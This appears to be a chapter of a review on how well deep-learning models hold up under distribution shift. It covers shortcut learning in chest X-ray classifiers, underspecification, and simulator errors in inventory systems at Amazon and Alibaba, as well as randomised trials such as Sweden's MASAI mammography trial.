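Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested them on new images from all three systems.

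They evaluated the networks by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
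| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Chance could explain the first two drops in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia. The other three drops were statistically significant.

The pooled network's score of 0.931 mostly reflects differences between the hospitals rather than signs of pneumonia in the lungs. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's. As a result, over 90% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scores 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the pooled network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital.

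The pooled network could use this rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department apart without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a network built for a single hospital could take the same kind of shortcut.

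Zech and colleagues tested whether this was the cause by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
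| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, a patient's hospital gave no information about whether they had the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. Every training set with unequal rates raised the network's score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. Because the investigators changed only the rates, this is good evidence that the unequal rates caused the difference.

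AUC understates the practical loss. Zech and colleagues set the pooled network's threshold on each test set so that it flagged at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At these thresholds, its specificity was 71% on images from the training hospitals and 23% on images from Indiana. It would have flagged 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, along with about 2,900 images without pneumonia.

Some of the gap may come from the labels, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues didn't ask radiologists to read the same test images, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. They cite an earlier retinal study in which a network's agreement with human experts ranged from 66% to 91% across outside datasets.

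### COVID-19 and learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* mentions a skin-lesion network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

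Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. Following common practice, they took 408 COVID-19 images from a collection of journal figures and web pages, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from NIH. As a result, any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, also separated patients with the disease from those without it.

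The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian images also did much worse when tested on the first dataset. This second drop was more surprising because the Valencian images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. A smaller network and a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, had gaps just as large, so using a simpler model did not help. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because some patients in Valencia had a positive laboratory test but clear lungs, so the two datasets might have defined the disease differently.

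Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, often pointed to left-right markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays and confirmed that these features affected the network's output. In one pair of images, putting the marker from the COVID-positive X-ray on the negative one raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold. Only about four of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

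Some saliency maps also highlighted the lungs, so the networks used them to some extent. But DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They also found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both datasets, so passing an external validation doesn't prove that a network detects the disease. Zech and colleagues describe a hypothetical network for diagnosing collapsed lungs that instead detects the chest tube doctors insert as treatment. It could score well at every hospital and still miss new patients in the emergency department, who don't have a tube yet.

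Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers designed to detect particular image properties. These classifiers could separate COVID-19 images from others by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Valencian archive that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' second set of COVID-19 images. A dataset that passes this check can therefore still contain other shortcuts once someone combines it with images from elsewhere.

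### Identical training, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data can't be the whole problem. They call a training process underspecified when it could produce many networks that score equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't tell these networks apart by their test scores, so arbitrary details such as random starting values determine which one they get.

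Besides the ten retinal networks that differed on an unfamiliar camera, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The copies of each network differed only in the random numbers used in training. They tested all 80 on ordinary photographs and on heavily degraded versions of them. The last row of the table covers ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

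| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

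Average scores fell steeply, but the sign of underspecification is how much the scores varied between copies of the same model. The standard deviation among the ResNet-50 copies was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary images would not have helped much, because that score was only weakly related to the scores on degraded images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

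The results for skin conditions were less clear. Ten identically trained networks varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation in all of these except type IV on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

Underspecification also means that stress test results apply only to the network tested. If a company retrains its model every few weeks, each version may respond differently to a blurred image or an unusual month, even when the ordinary test score hasn't changed. Developers would have to repeat the stress tests after every retraining.

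### Degraded images and simulated roads

The degraded photographs give some idea of how bad weather or a faulty camera could affect a car's perception. Fog lowers contrast, and a vibrating camera produces blur. D'Amour and colleagues note that people cope easily with many changes that confuse image classifiers, although they did not test people on these images. The figures are not error rates for cars, because the photographs show single objects and were degraded at the most severe level. A car also receives many images a second and may have radar and lidar, which are much less affected by darkness than cameras are.

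Tests on recorded drives are closer to the real task. Researchers feed a recording to the network and compare its steering with the human driver's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include such a test in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They count an error whenever the predicted steering angle is off by more than a set limit, and average the counts over a range of limits up to 25 degrees.

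Such "open-loop" tests are limited because the network's mistakes don't move the car. Suppose a network always turns the front wheels half a degree too far to the left. The next recorded image still shows the car in the middle of its lane, where the human driver kept it, so the error looks small and constant. On a road at 54 km/h, the same error would move a typical car about 1.4 metres sideways in two seconds unless something corrected it.

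Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because they put the car in positions that are rare in the training data. Suppose a network makes an error on 1% of images from ordinary positions. On a recording of 100 such images, it makes one error on average. If the network is driving, and its first error takes the car so far from familiar positions that it never recovers, it gets about 37 of 100 images wrong on average. This is a pessimistic case, since real systems recover from many errors, but it shows why two networks with the same open-loop score can drive very differently.

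Closed-loop simulation captures this effect. It also lets investigators stage situations too rare or dangerous to test on a road. They can have a simulated child run out from behind a van a thousand times at slightly different speeds, or switch off a camera halfway through a turn. They can repeat a run with a different software version and compare the results.

However, a simulator introduces its own distribution shift. Its images differ from those of a real camera, and its other drivers follow rules that a programmer or another model supplied. If these drivers always brake when the car cuts in front of them, a network that cuts in too often will seem safe, while a reasonable network will seem reckless if they never brake. Developers therefore need to stage some of the simulated situations on a test track and check that the car behaves the same way.

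### Forecasts before and after a disruption

*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) reports a backtest across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models forecast Portugal's electricity demand for the next day in 15-minute steps. The same design would suit inventory forecasting, although electricity differs from inventory in important ways.

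They first trained three types of network on data from 2009 to 2017, used 2018 data to choose the settings, and tested the networks on 2019, an ordinary year. The best versions had average errors of 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%. A simpler method, based on past sequences of days that resemble the latest ones, had an error of 3.3%.

Pelekis and colleagues then moved every period forward by a year, so that the test fell in 2020. Errors rose sharply in spring and summer, although the networks had an extra year of training data. N-BEATS, the most accurate network in the 2019 test, was one of the two that lost the most accuracy during the spring lockdown. The least accurate in 2019, a temporal convolutional network, lost much less. The researchers suggest that this was because it had fitted the old pattern less closely. That is plausible, but results from three networks in one country during one disruption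 are not enough to establish it. The researchers did not test the simpler method on 2020, so the study does not show whether it would have lost less accuracy than the networks.

The networks' weights stayed fixed, but each day they received the previous day's actual demand, an advantage that many stock systems lack. Within about a week of the start of the lockdown, most of their input data came from lockdown days. A shop that orders once a week and waits another week for delivery has to forecast much further ahead, and stockouts hide part of its demand, so a similar shock would probably do more damage there.

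Evidence on retail demand is weaker. Banh, Nguyen and Hoang (2026), in *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming*, compared N-BEATS with MSTL, a statistical method that separates a series into trend, seasonal cycles and noise. They trained both on 158 weeks of sales and tested them on the next four. N-BEATS's forecasts were off by an average of 86 units a week, and MSTL's by 371.

Four weeks of one series are too few to rank the methods. The statistical method may well have had poor settings too, since it missed by three quarters of the roughly 480 units a week that N-BEATS forecast (1,918 over the four weeks). Banh and colleagues sensibly restricted the test to a stable period because the records for the final month were incomplete, so the comparison does not show how the methods perform during disruptions.

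Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* that no single forecasting method does well on every kind of demand. Their system picks one of six models using the last 35 days of sales and the six models' forecasts. All six are neural networks, though, so the system can't switch to a simple method when the networks fail together.

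Any backtest that spans a disruption should include a simple forecasting method. If weekly demand for a product jumps from 100 to 300 and stays there, a rule that predicts last week's sales is wrong by 200 in the first week and correct after that, as long as the shop has enough stock to meet demand. A network that gives weight to a year of history may take longer to adjust. The simple rule would do badly in ordinary times if sales were noisy or seasonal, so a company needs results from both ordinary and disrupted periods to choose between the two.

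Pretrained time-series models create a further problem for backtests. Developers train these models on large collections of series from many fields, and users apply them to their own data with little or no further training. If the training data runs to 2023, a backtest on 2020 is not a fair test, because the model may have trained on other retailers' sales from the same period, or even on the test series itself. A fair test needs a disruption that began after the training data ended.

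### Whether one good score predicts another

Corso and colleagues compared more than 500 models and found that their five reliability scores were largely independent. This suggests that good performance on one measure doesn't imply good performance on the rest, which makes stress tests more necessary. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, classified land use in satellite images, or found tumours in tissue slides. The researchers trained 287 of the models and took the others from earlier work.

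Because the scores were independent, improving one rarely harmed another. Combining several models improved nearly all the scores on the wildlife task, although going from four models to five helped little. Starting from a pretrained network helped with shifted data, calibration and the detection of unsuitable inputs. Training on deliberately manipulated images was the only method that consistently made models highly resistant to such images.

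*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 models on nine measures, all using everyday photographs. Most of the measures improved together. More accurate models tended to keep more of their accuracy on drawings and silhouettes, and to have smaller differences between their best and worst categories. Calibration was mostly unrelated to the other measures, and resistance to manipulated images was not significantly related to performance on corrupted or unfamiliar ones.

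Differences in study design help reconcile the two results. Hesse and colleagues included models of very different ages and sizes, and modern networks outperform older ones in many respects. Corso and colleagues compared training methods on each of three narrower tasks and measured somewhat different qualities.

Even in the later study, the general trend can be a poor guide to particular models. Hesse and colleagues compared standard training with a newer, longer training recipe for 19 network designs. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 79% and 80%. On corrupted images, the standard networks kept 50% of their accuracy, while those trained with the newer recipe kept 6%. A buyer who relied on the overall correlation would have expected the two groups to perform about equally on corrupted images.

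### Larger models and more varied data

Larger networks and more training data have clearly narrowed some of the gaps. BiT kept about 60% of its accuracy under motion blur, while ResNet-50 kept 13%, but the two networks differ in both size and training data, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Hesse and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of data by comparing networks of the same size trained on a smaller or a larger collection of photographs. For transformers, a common modern design, the larger collection raised average accuracy from 81% to 84%, and the share of accuracy they kept on unfamiliar kinds of images rose from 61% to 69%. Convolutional networks, an older design, improved on corrupted images but not on unfamiliar kinds of images. When Corso and colleagues compared transformers of different sizes, the larger ones did only slightly better on most measures.

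Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, kept essentially all of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, while comparable standard networks kept 56%. But they were less accurate on ordinary photographs (74% against 81%), and their calibration error was nearly eight times as large. A hospital that used such a model's probabilities to decide which patients to recall could be worse off, even if the model stayed accurate on images from a new scanner.

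In medicine, the source of the extra data matters as much as the amount. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, adding data from a second hospital with a different rate of disease gave the network a new shortcut. Adding hospitals should help more when the rate of disease is similar in each hospital's data. Pretraining may not remove the problem either. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, a large pretrained network scored lower on one manufacturer's images.

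Larger models can also remain underspecified. The BiT copies were far more accurate than the ResNet-50 copies on images with changed contrast, but their accuracy varied more than twice as much from copy to copy. A developer who moves to a larger model can expect better average accuracy under changed conditions, but may still, by chance, get a copy that is less accurate than that average.

### From a test score to a failure rate

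A controlled test measures accuracy under a given condition, but not how often that condition occurs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues combine the two in a weighted average, like the one for the two retinal cameras. With the ResNet-50 figures for ordinary and blurred photographs, overall accuracy would be about 75% if 1% of images were blurred and 63% if 20% were. The test provides the accuracy for each condition, but the share of images in each condition has to come from the setting where the network will be used. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate these shares with software that flags unusual inputs. In simulated deployments on five image datasets, their accuracy estimates were typically off by one to ten percentage points.

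The same reasoning applies to driving simulations. If a car fails in 2% of simulated emergencies, and such emergencies occur once every 10,000 miles, it should fail about once every 500,000 miles. If they occur ten times as often, it should fail about once every 50,000 miles. These estimates assume that the simulated emergencies are as difficult as real ones, and investigators rarely know whether they are when designing the simulations.

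Researchers also tend to choose changes that are easy to produce. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on how to select test inputs for neural networks. Eleven covered deliberately manipulated inputs and eight covered corrupted ones, both of which software can generate. Only two covered natural shifts, which usually require new data, and none covered label shift, which caused the extra false alarms in the screening example.

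Some investigators select inputs that are likely to cause errors, which is a good way to find faults but gives a biased estimate of how common they are. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods and found that those that chose a varied set of inputs were among the best for estimating accuracy, and did better than methods designed for that purpose.

Even an accurate error rate does not measure how often errors cause harm. An inflated forecast may do no harm if the warehouse is already full and the software orders no more. Zech and colleagues' networks received only an X-ray, while a doctor also considers the patient's symptoms and history before diagnosing pneumonia. Some of the 2,900 false alarms in Indiana would have taken a radiologist only a few seconds each. Others might have led to unnecessary antibiotics, and a busy radiologist might have started to ignore the flags.

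## Randomised trials and field experiments

To find out whether patients or businesses are better off with a network, researchers have to use it for real work and compare the results with those of a control group doing similar work at the same time without it.

### What a control group adds

For 30 days in September 2025, the Chinese online retailer JD.com used a neural network to order 331 snack products. According to *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), holding those products in stock cost 3.7% more than in September 2024, when the company's older algorithm ordered them. Over the same period, holding costs rose by 22% for similar products that the older algorithm still ordered. Without that comparison, the network would have seemed slightly worse than the older algorithm. One possible cause of the rise across the category is the Mid-Autumn Festival, a busy time for cakes, which fell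 on 17 September in 2024 and on 6 October in 2025.

Economists call this comparison of two changes "difference-in-differences". It removes any influence that affects both groups equally and any earlier gap between them. At JD.com the earlier gap was large. The last column of the table subtracts the gap from September 2024, when the same algorithm placed the orders for both groups.

| | Network's products against control products, September 2025 | After subtracting the gap of September 2024 |
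|---|---|---|
| Time goods spend in stock | 5.27 days shorter | 4.07 days shorter |
| In-stock rate | 2.29% higher | 0.47% higher |
| Holding cost | 30% lower | About 15% lower |

The paper's summary gives the figures in the first column. Most of the apparent gain in availability, and about half of the gain in holding cost, existed before the network was introduced.

The method still assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without the network. JD.com's managers picked the 331 products, favouring those whose orders staff rarely altered. The researchers then looked for control products with similar demand and turnover, but they could match only on what they had recorded. If products are assigned to the network at random, the groups differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody recorded, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

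Randomised trials can still give biased results, because the two groups can affect each other. Customers who find one brand of jerky sold out may buy another. If the network keeps its own brands in stock, the control brands lose those sales and sit in the warehouse longer. The gap between the groups then overstates what the retailer would gain by using the network everywhere.

### Amazon's wrong model of deliveries

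*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) describes three live tests at a large online retailer, evidently Amazon, where most of the researchers were employed. The tests lasted several months and covered thousands of products. Control products stayed under the existing "base stock" policy, which sets a target stock level for each product and orders enough to reach it.

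The researchers had trained the first network in a simulator that replayed past sales, prices and costs. Replaying history works well for demand, because the number of people who want shampoo hardly depends on how much the retailer orders. It works less well for deliveries, because the network places orders that nobody placed at the time, and the simulator has to estimate what the supplier would have sent.

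The first simulator drew a delivery time at random and assumed the whole order arrived then. Real suppliers often split an order into several shipments spread over weeks, or send 75 units when the retailer asked for 100. The retailer's software also rounds orders to full cases or to a supplier's minimum quantity.

Suppose a product sells 100 units a week and the network orders 200, due in two weeks. In the simulator, all 200 arrive together and last two weeks. In reality, 80 arrive on time, 70 come two weeks later and 50 never come, so the product sells out within days. The network then receives a low stock figure and orders more, but that order is also late and incomplete. Training could not have taught the network to keep extra stock in case of short deliveries, because deliveries in the simulator were never short.

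The live test fits this account. The network ordered 31.1% more than the existing policy, yet inventory fell by 15.2%. Neither sales nor reward (roughly, income from sales minus the cost of the stock) changed significantly. Over several months, the goods that arrive must equal the goods sold plus any change in stock. With sales about level and stock lower, arrivals cannot have risen by nearly 31%. If they stayed level, the share of ordered goods that suppliers delivered was about a quarter lower than under the old policy.

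Andaz and colleagues tested the main link in this chain of events, though they don't describe the chain in as much detail. They trained a second network on purchase orders for 250,000 products to generate realistic deliveries week by week, including split and partial ones. They then added it to the simulator and reran the first policy on the same data. The simulated effect on inventory now matched the live one, which is good evidence that the first simulator had modelled deliveries wrongly.

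They then trained a new ordering policy in the corrected simulator and ran two randomised trials of it.

| Change against the existing policy | First policy | New policy, first trial | New policy, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |

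In the first trial of the new policy, some of the extra sales may have come from holding 11% more stock. The reward formula doesn't fully count the cost of that stock because it has no separate charge for warehouse space. For the second trial, the researchers chose a version they expected to hold about as much inventory as the existing policy. The gain shrank but remained significant, so better timing or product choice probably accounts for much of it.

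The new delivery model fixed the problem because it represented something the older model left out altogether. It was slightly less accurate at predicting delivery times than a network built only for that purpose, so a developer who compared the two on forecast error alone could easily have kept the less useful one.

Even the corrected simulator showed much bigger gains than the live trials. In a simulated year, the new policy earned 17.8% more than a simple base-stock rule, and the first policy earned 9.6% more. The comparison isn't exact, because the control in the live trials was the company's production system, which may well have been better than the base-stock rule. Still, Amazon's experience supports *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), which lists the reliance on accurate simulators among the main limits of reinforcement learning.

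The delivery model had learned from orders placed nearly all by the old policy, so it could have failed on different orders from the new one. Andaz and colleagues checked this in the last trial and found its forecasts about as accurate for the new policy's orders as for the old policy's. They did not have a similar check for a change in the suppliers. The data for the simulated year end on 1 February 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic disrupted deliveries around the world.

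### Alibaba's rollout

Alibaba trained its ordering network in a simulator that, much like Amazon's first one, assumes every order arrives in full after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues concede that a network trained this way could run short of stock if real delivery times were highly random. In their experience, though, a simpler simulator makes training easier by enough to justify the loss of realism. They had already seen live results when they wrote this, so their disagreement with Amazon may just reflect different suppliers.

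The way Alibaba's software calculates orders may also help. It orders just enough to bring the stock in the warehouse and on the way up to the network's base-stock target, and nothing if the total already meets or exceeds that target. With a target of 500 units, 180 in the warehouse and 200 coming, it orders 120. If a supplier cancels 50 of the 200 units, the next order grows by 50, regardless of what the network learned about deliveries.

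Xie and colleagues describe the base-stock form as a remapping of orders that rules nothing out. To order 300 units in the first case, for example, the network could output a target of 680. But the form makes sensible orders easier to learn. In tests on past data, Alibaba's preferred training method did far worse without the form and the five coefficients behind the target. Products were out of stock on an additional 10% of all days, and goods stayed in the warehouse six days longer. However, if the network sets a target for the wrong level of demand, the software will still order up to that target.

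Alibaba has three pieces of evidence from live use, none from a randomised trial. In July 2024 the company began using the neural network to manage 10% of its imported products, chosen because their inventory was in poor shape. Relative to the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their time in stock fell by 9.53 days. This comparison probably exaggerates the network's effect, because products chosen at their worst tend to recover somewhat anyway, and subtracting the trend in healthier products does not remove that recovery.

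The main rollout, in April 2025, covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left no good control group, so Alibaba simulated what its old algorithms would have ordered that month, given the actual delivery times. By this comparison, the network cut the time in stock by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The company estimated that this reduced inventory by 350 million yuan, which would save about 13 million yuan a year in capital costs.

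An effect of one day is much smaller than one of nine and a half, as one would expect after a pilot on the most troubled products. It is also small enough for errors in the simulation to matter. The study compares a real outcome for the new system with a simulated one for the old system, so any error in the simulation counts as an effect of the network. Simulating the new system too, and comparing the result with the real outcome, would give some idea of how large such errors are.

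For the third part, Alibaba compared imported products in July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024. The researchers chose these months because they had no major promotions. Goods spent 20% less time in stock in 2025, and the company told its academic partners that stockouts had not become noticeably worse. The network was retrained at least once during the period, so this is some evidence that retraining didn't disrupt its performance. By October 2025 the network was ordering everything that Alibaba stocks for Tmall.

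Choosing calm months makes the two years easier to compare, but the comparison then contains almost no information about disruptions. These are a particular concern because Alibaba retrains on the most recent 90 days. A network retrained in early October has been trained on data from July, August and September, which include neither of China's biggest online sales, in June and November. The network does receive information about coming promotions, but only a test during such a sale could show how well it uses that information when its training data contain no promotion of similar size.

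Zhao and colleagues found this problem in a simulation with data from a major JD.com promotion. Their standard network didn't build up stock before the surge. Ordinary days dominated its training data, so it had learned the trade-off that suits those days. To correct this, they trained it further on a small set of decisions by human experts. This increased the reduction in total holding and stockout costs, relative to JD.com's existing system, from 9.9% to 11.2%. The correction relied on someone knowing in advance about the promotion, and such knowledge isn't available for a pandemic or an unexpected port closure.

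A retailer can keep a control group even after a full rollout. If Alibaba left a random 1% of its million or more combinations of product and warehouse under the old algorithm, it would have at least 10,000 to compare with those under the network every month, including volatile ones. Ordering for that 1% would be slightly worse, assuming the network is better.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

In all of these experiments, mainly money was at stake. In Sierra Leone, a team from the University of Pennsylvania and the government tested software that allocates medicines to clinics, including drugs for bleeding after childbirth and for eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that causes seizures. The country has one of the world's highest rates of maternal death. Patients may have no other source of these drugs, so the model affects their safety.

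The software forecasts how much of each product every clinic will need and divides the limited national stock among them. An early version of the method used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, so it is evidence about machine learning in supply chains more than about deep networks. Many clinics keep poor records, and those with the worst records tend to have the greatest need. A model trained only on good records would favour clinics that were already well supplied. For clinics with poor records, the team used patterns, such as seasonal demand, from clinics with better data, and estimated a baseline from census figures and travel times.

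A pilot in five districts raised consumption of the allocated products by an estimated 19%. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports a rise of 32% at clinics serving poorer and more remote communities. The government then extended the system nationwide. It covers about two million women and young children and costs $30 a month to run on a server. Officials can override any recommendation, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software and the officials' decisions.

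The team's data page, *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines* (2026), describes a staggered rollout evaluated with synthetic difference-in-differences. Researchers weight the districts that don't yet have the system so that their past consumption resembles that of the districts that do, then compare how the two groups change. The country has only 16 districts, so an unusual quarter in one or two could shift the estimate noticeably. The estimate could also exaggerate the national benefit if the pilot districts received medicine that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because consumption would rise in one group and fall in the other. The published data include control products, which should help other researchers check for some of these problems.

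The headline result also measures drug consumption, which is only a proxy for health. A clinic that dispenses more of a drug has probably treated more patients who needed it, but the result doesn't include deaths or complications.

One of the researchers describes the fieldwork in *Behind the Paper*. The team had wondered whether to prioritise small rural clinics or protect larger ones from stockouts. Visits showed that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients in an emergency had to travel to the larger ones. Modelling every clinic as open would have introduced the same kind of error as in Amazon's first simulator.

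### Mammography in Sweden

In the standard Swedish breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support in the MASAI trial. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

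| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, with almost no additional false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the difference in detection was not quite statistically significant after the first 80,000 women (p = 0.052). It was significant by the end of the trial (p = 0.002).

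Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. If the software helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer interval cancers should appear.

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The team designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did, but it did not show that AI support was better by this measure. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI group also had fewer invasive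 interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger or more advanced (38 against 48), but these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* has a misleading title, since interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening did not find. The rise in sensitivity it reports, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start so, chance aside, about 65 cancers in the standard group probably remained undiscovered when the follow-up ended. The next screening may find some of them, at a later and perhaps more dangerous stage. Others may never do any harm. The trial's results so far can't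 distinguish the two kinds.

Every woman in the AI group still had at least one radiologist read her mammogram. According to AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers, lead author on the interval-cancer analysis, said the results might justify using AI to relieve radiologists but do not support replacing them.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reviews two other studies in which each woman instead served as her own control, because her mammogram was read both with and without AI. In AI-STREAM, from South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, and recalls did not change significantly. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (4% more, with a margin of error that just reaches zero). AI alone found 2% fewer than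 two radiologists, which was also within the limit set for "no worse".

Such paired designs need fewer women, because both readings cover the same women and chance differences between groups can't affect the comparison. But they can't show whether AI reduces interval cancers, because a woman diagnosed through either reading is treated, and nobody learns what would have happened if doctors had relied on the other reading alone.

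The same review calculates a pooled figure of 13% more cancers detected across the three studies, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more, but advises against using it. AI changed how many radiologists read each image in one study, assisted a single reader in another, and replaced a reader in the third, so the average doesn't describe the effect of any one of these uses. A hospital would do better to use the study closest to its own way of working.

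### Few medical devices have had such trials

Mammography is unusually well studied. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies the two areas with the strongest evidence of benefit as mammography and colonoscopy, where software points out possible growths during the examination. Both have had randomised trials. Lunde (2026) looked at all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. Twelve had posted results. Three devices had been assessed on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

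Those numbers probably overstate the neglect a little. Lunde searched only one trial registry and one publication database, so he will have missed some trials. Many AI devices also do simple tasks, such as outlining an organ on a scan, that don't warrant a trial measuring deaths. But even if he missed nine trials out of ten, three quarters of the devices would still have none. His criterion for patient outcomes is strict but reasonable. Interval cancers come closer to meeting it than detection rates do, but they are still only a proxy for deaths from breast cancer.

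Cost is part of the explanation. A retailer can randomise products without seeking consent and get results within weeks from records it already keeps, whereas a hospital has to recruit patients, often thousands of them, and follow them for years. Lunde also blames financial incentives and a route to authorisation that relies on a new device's similarity to older ones. A company that can sell a device without a trial risks a null result by running one.

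### Why driverless cars have no comparable trials

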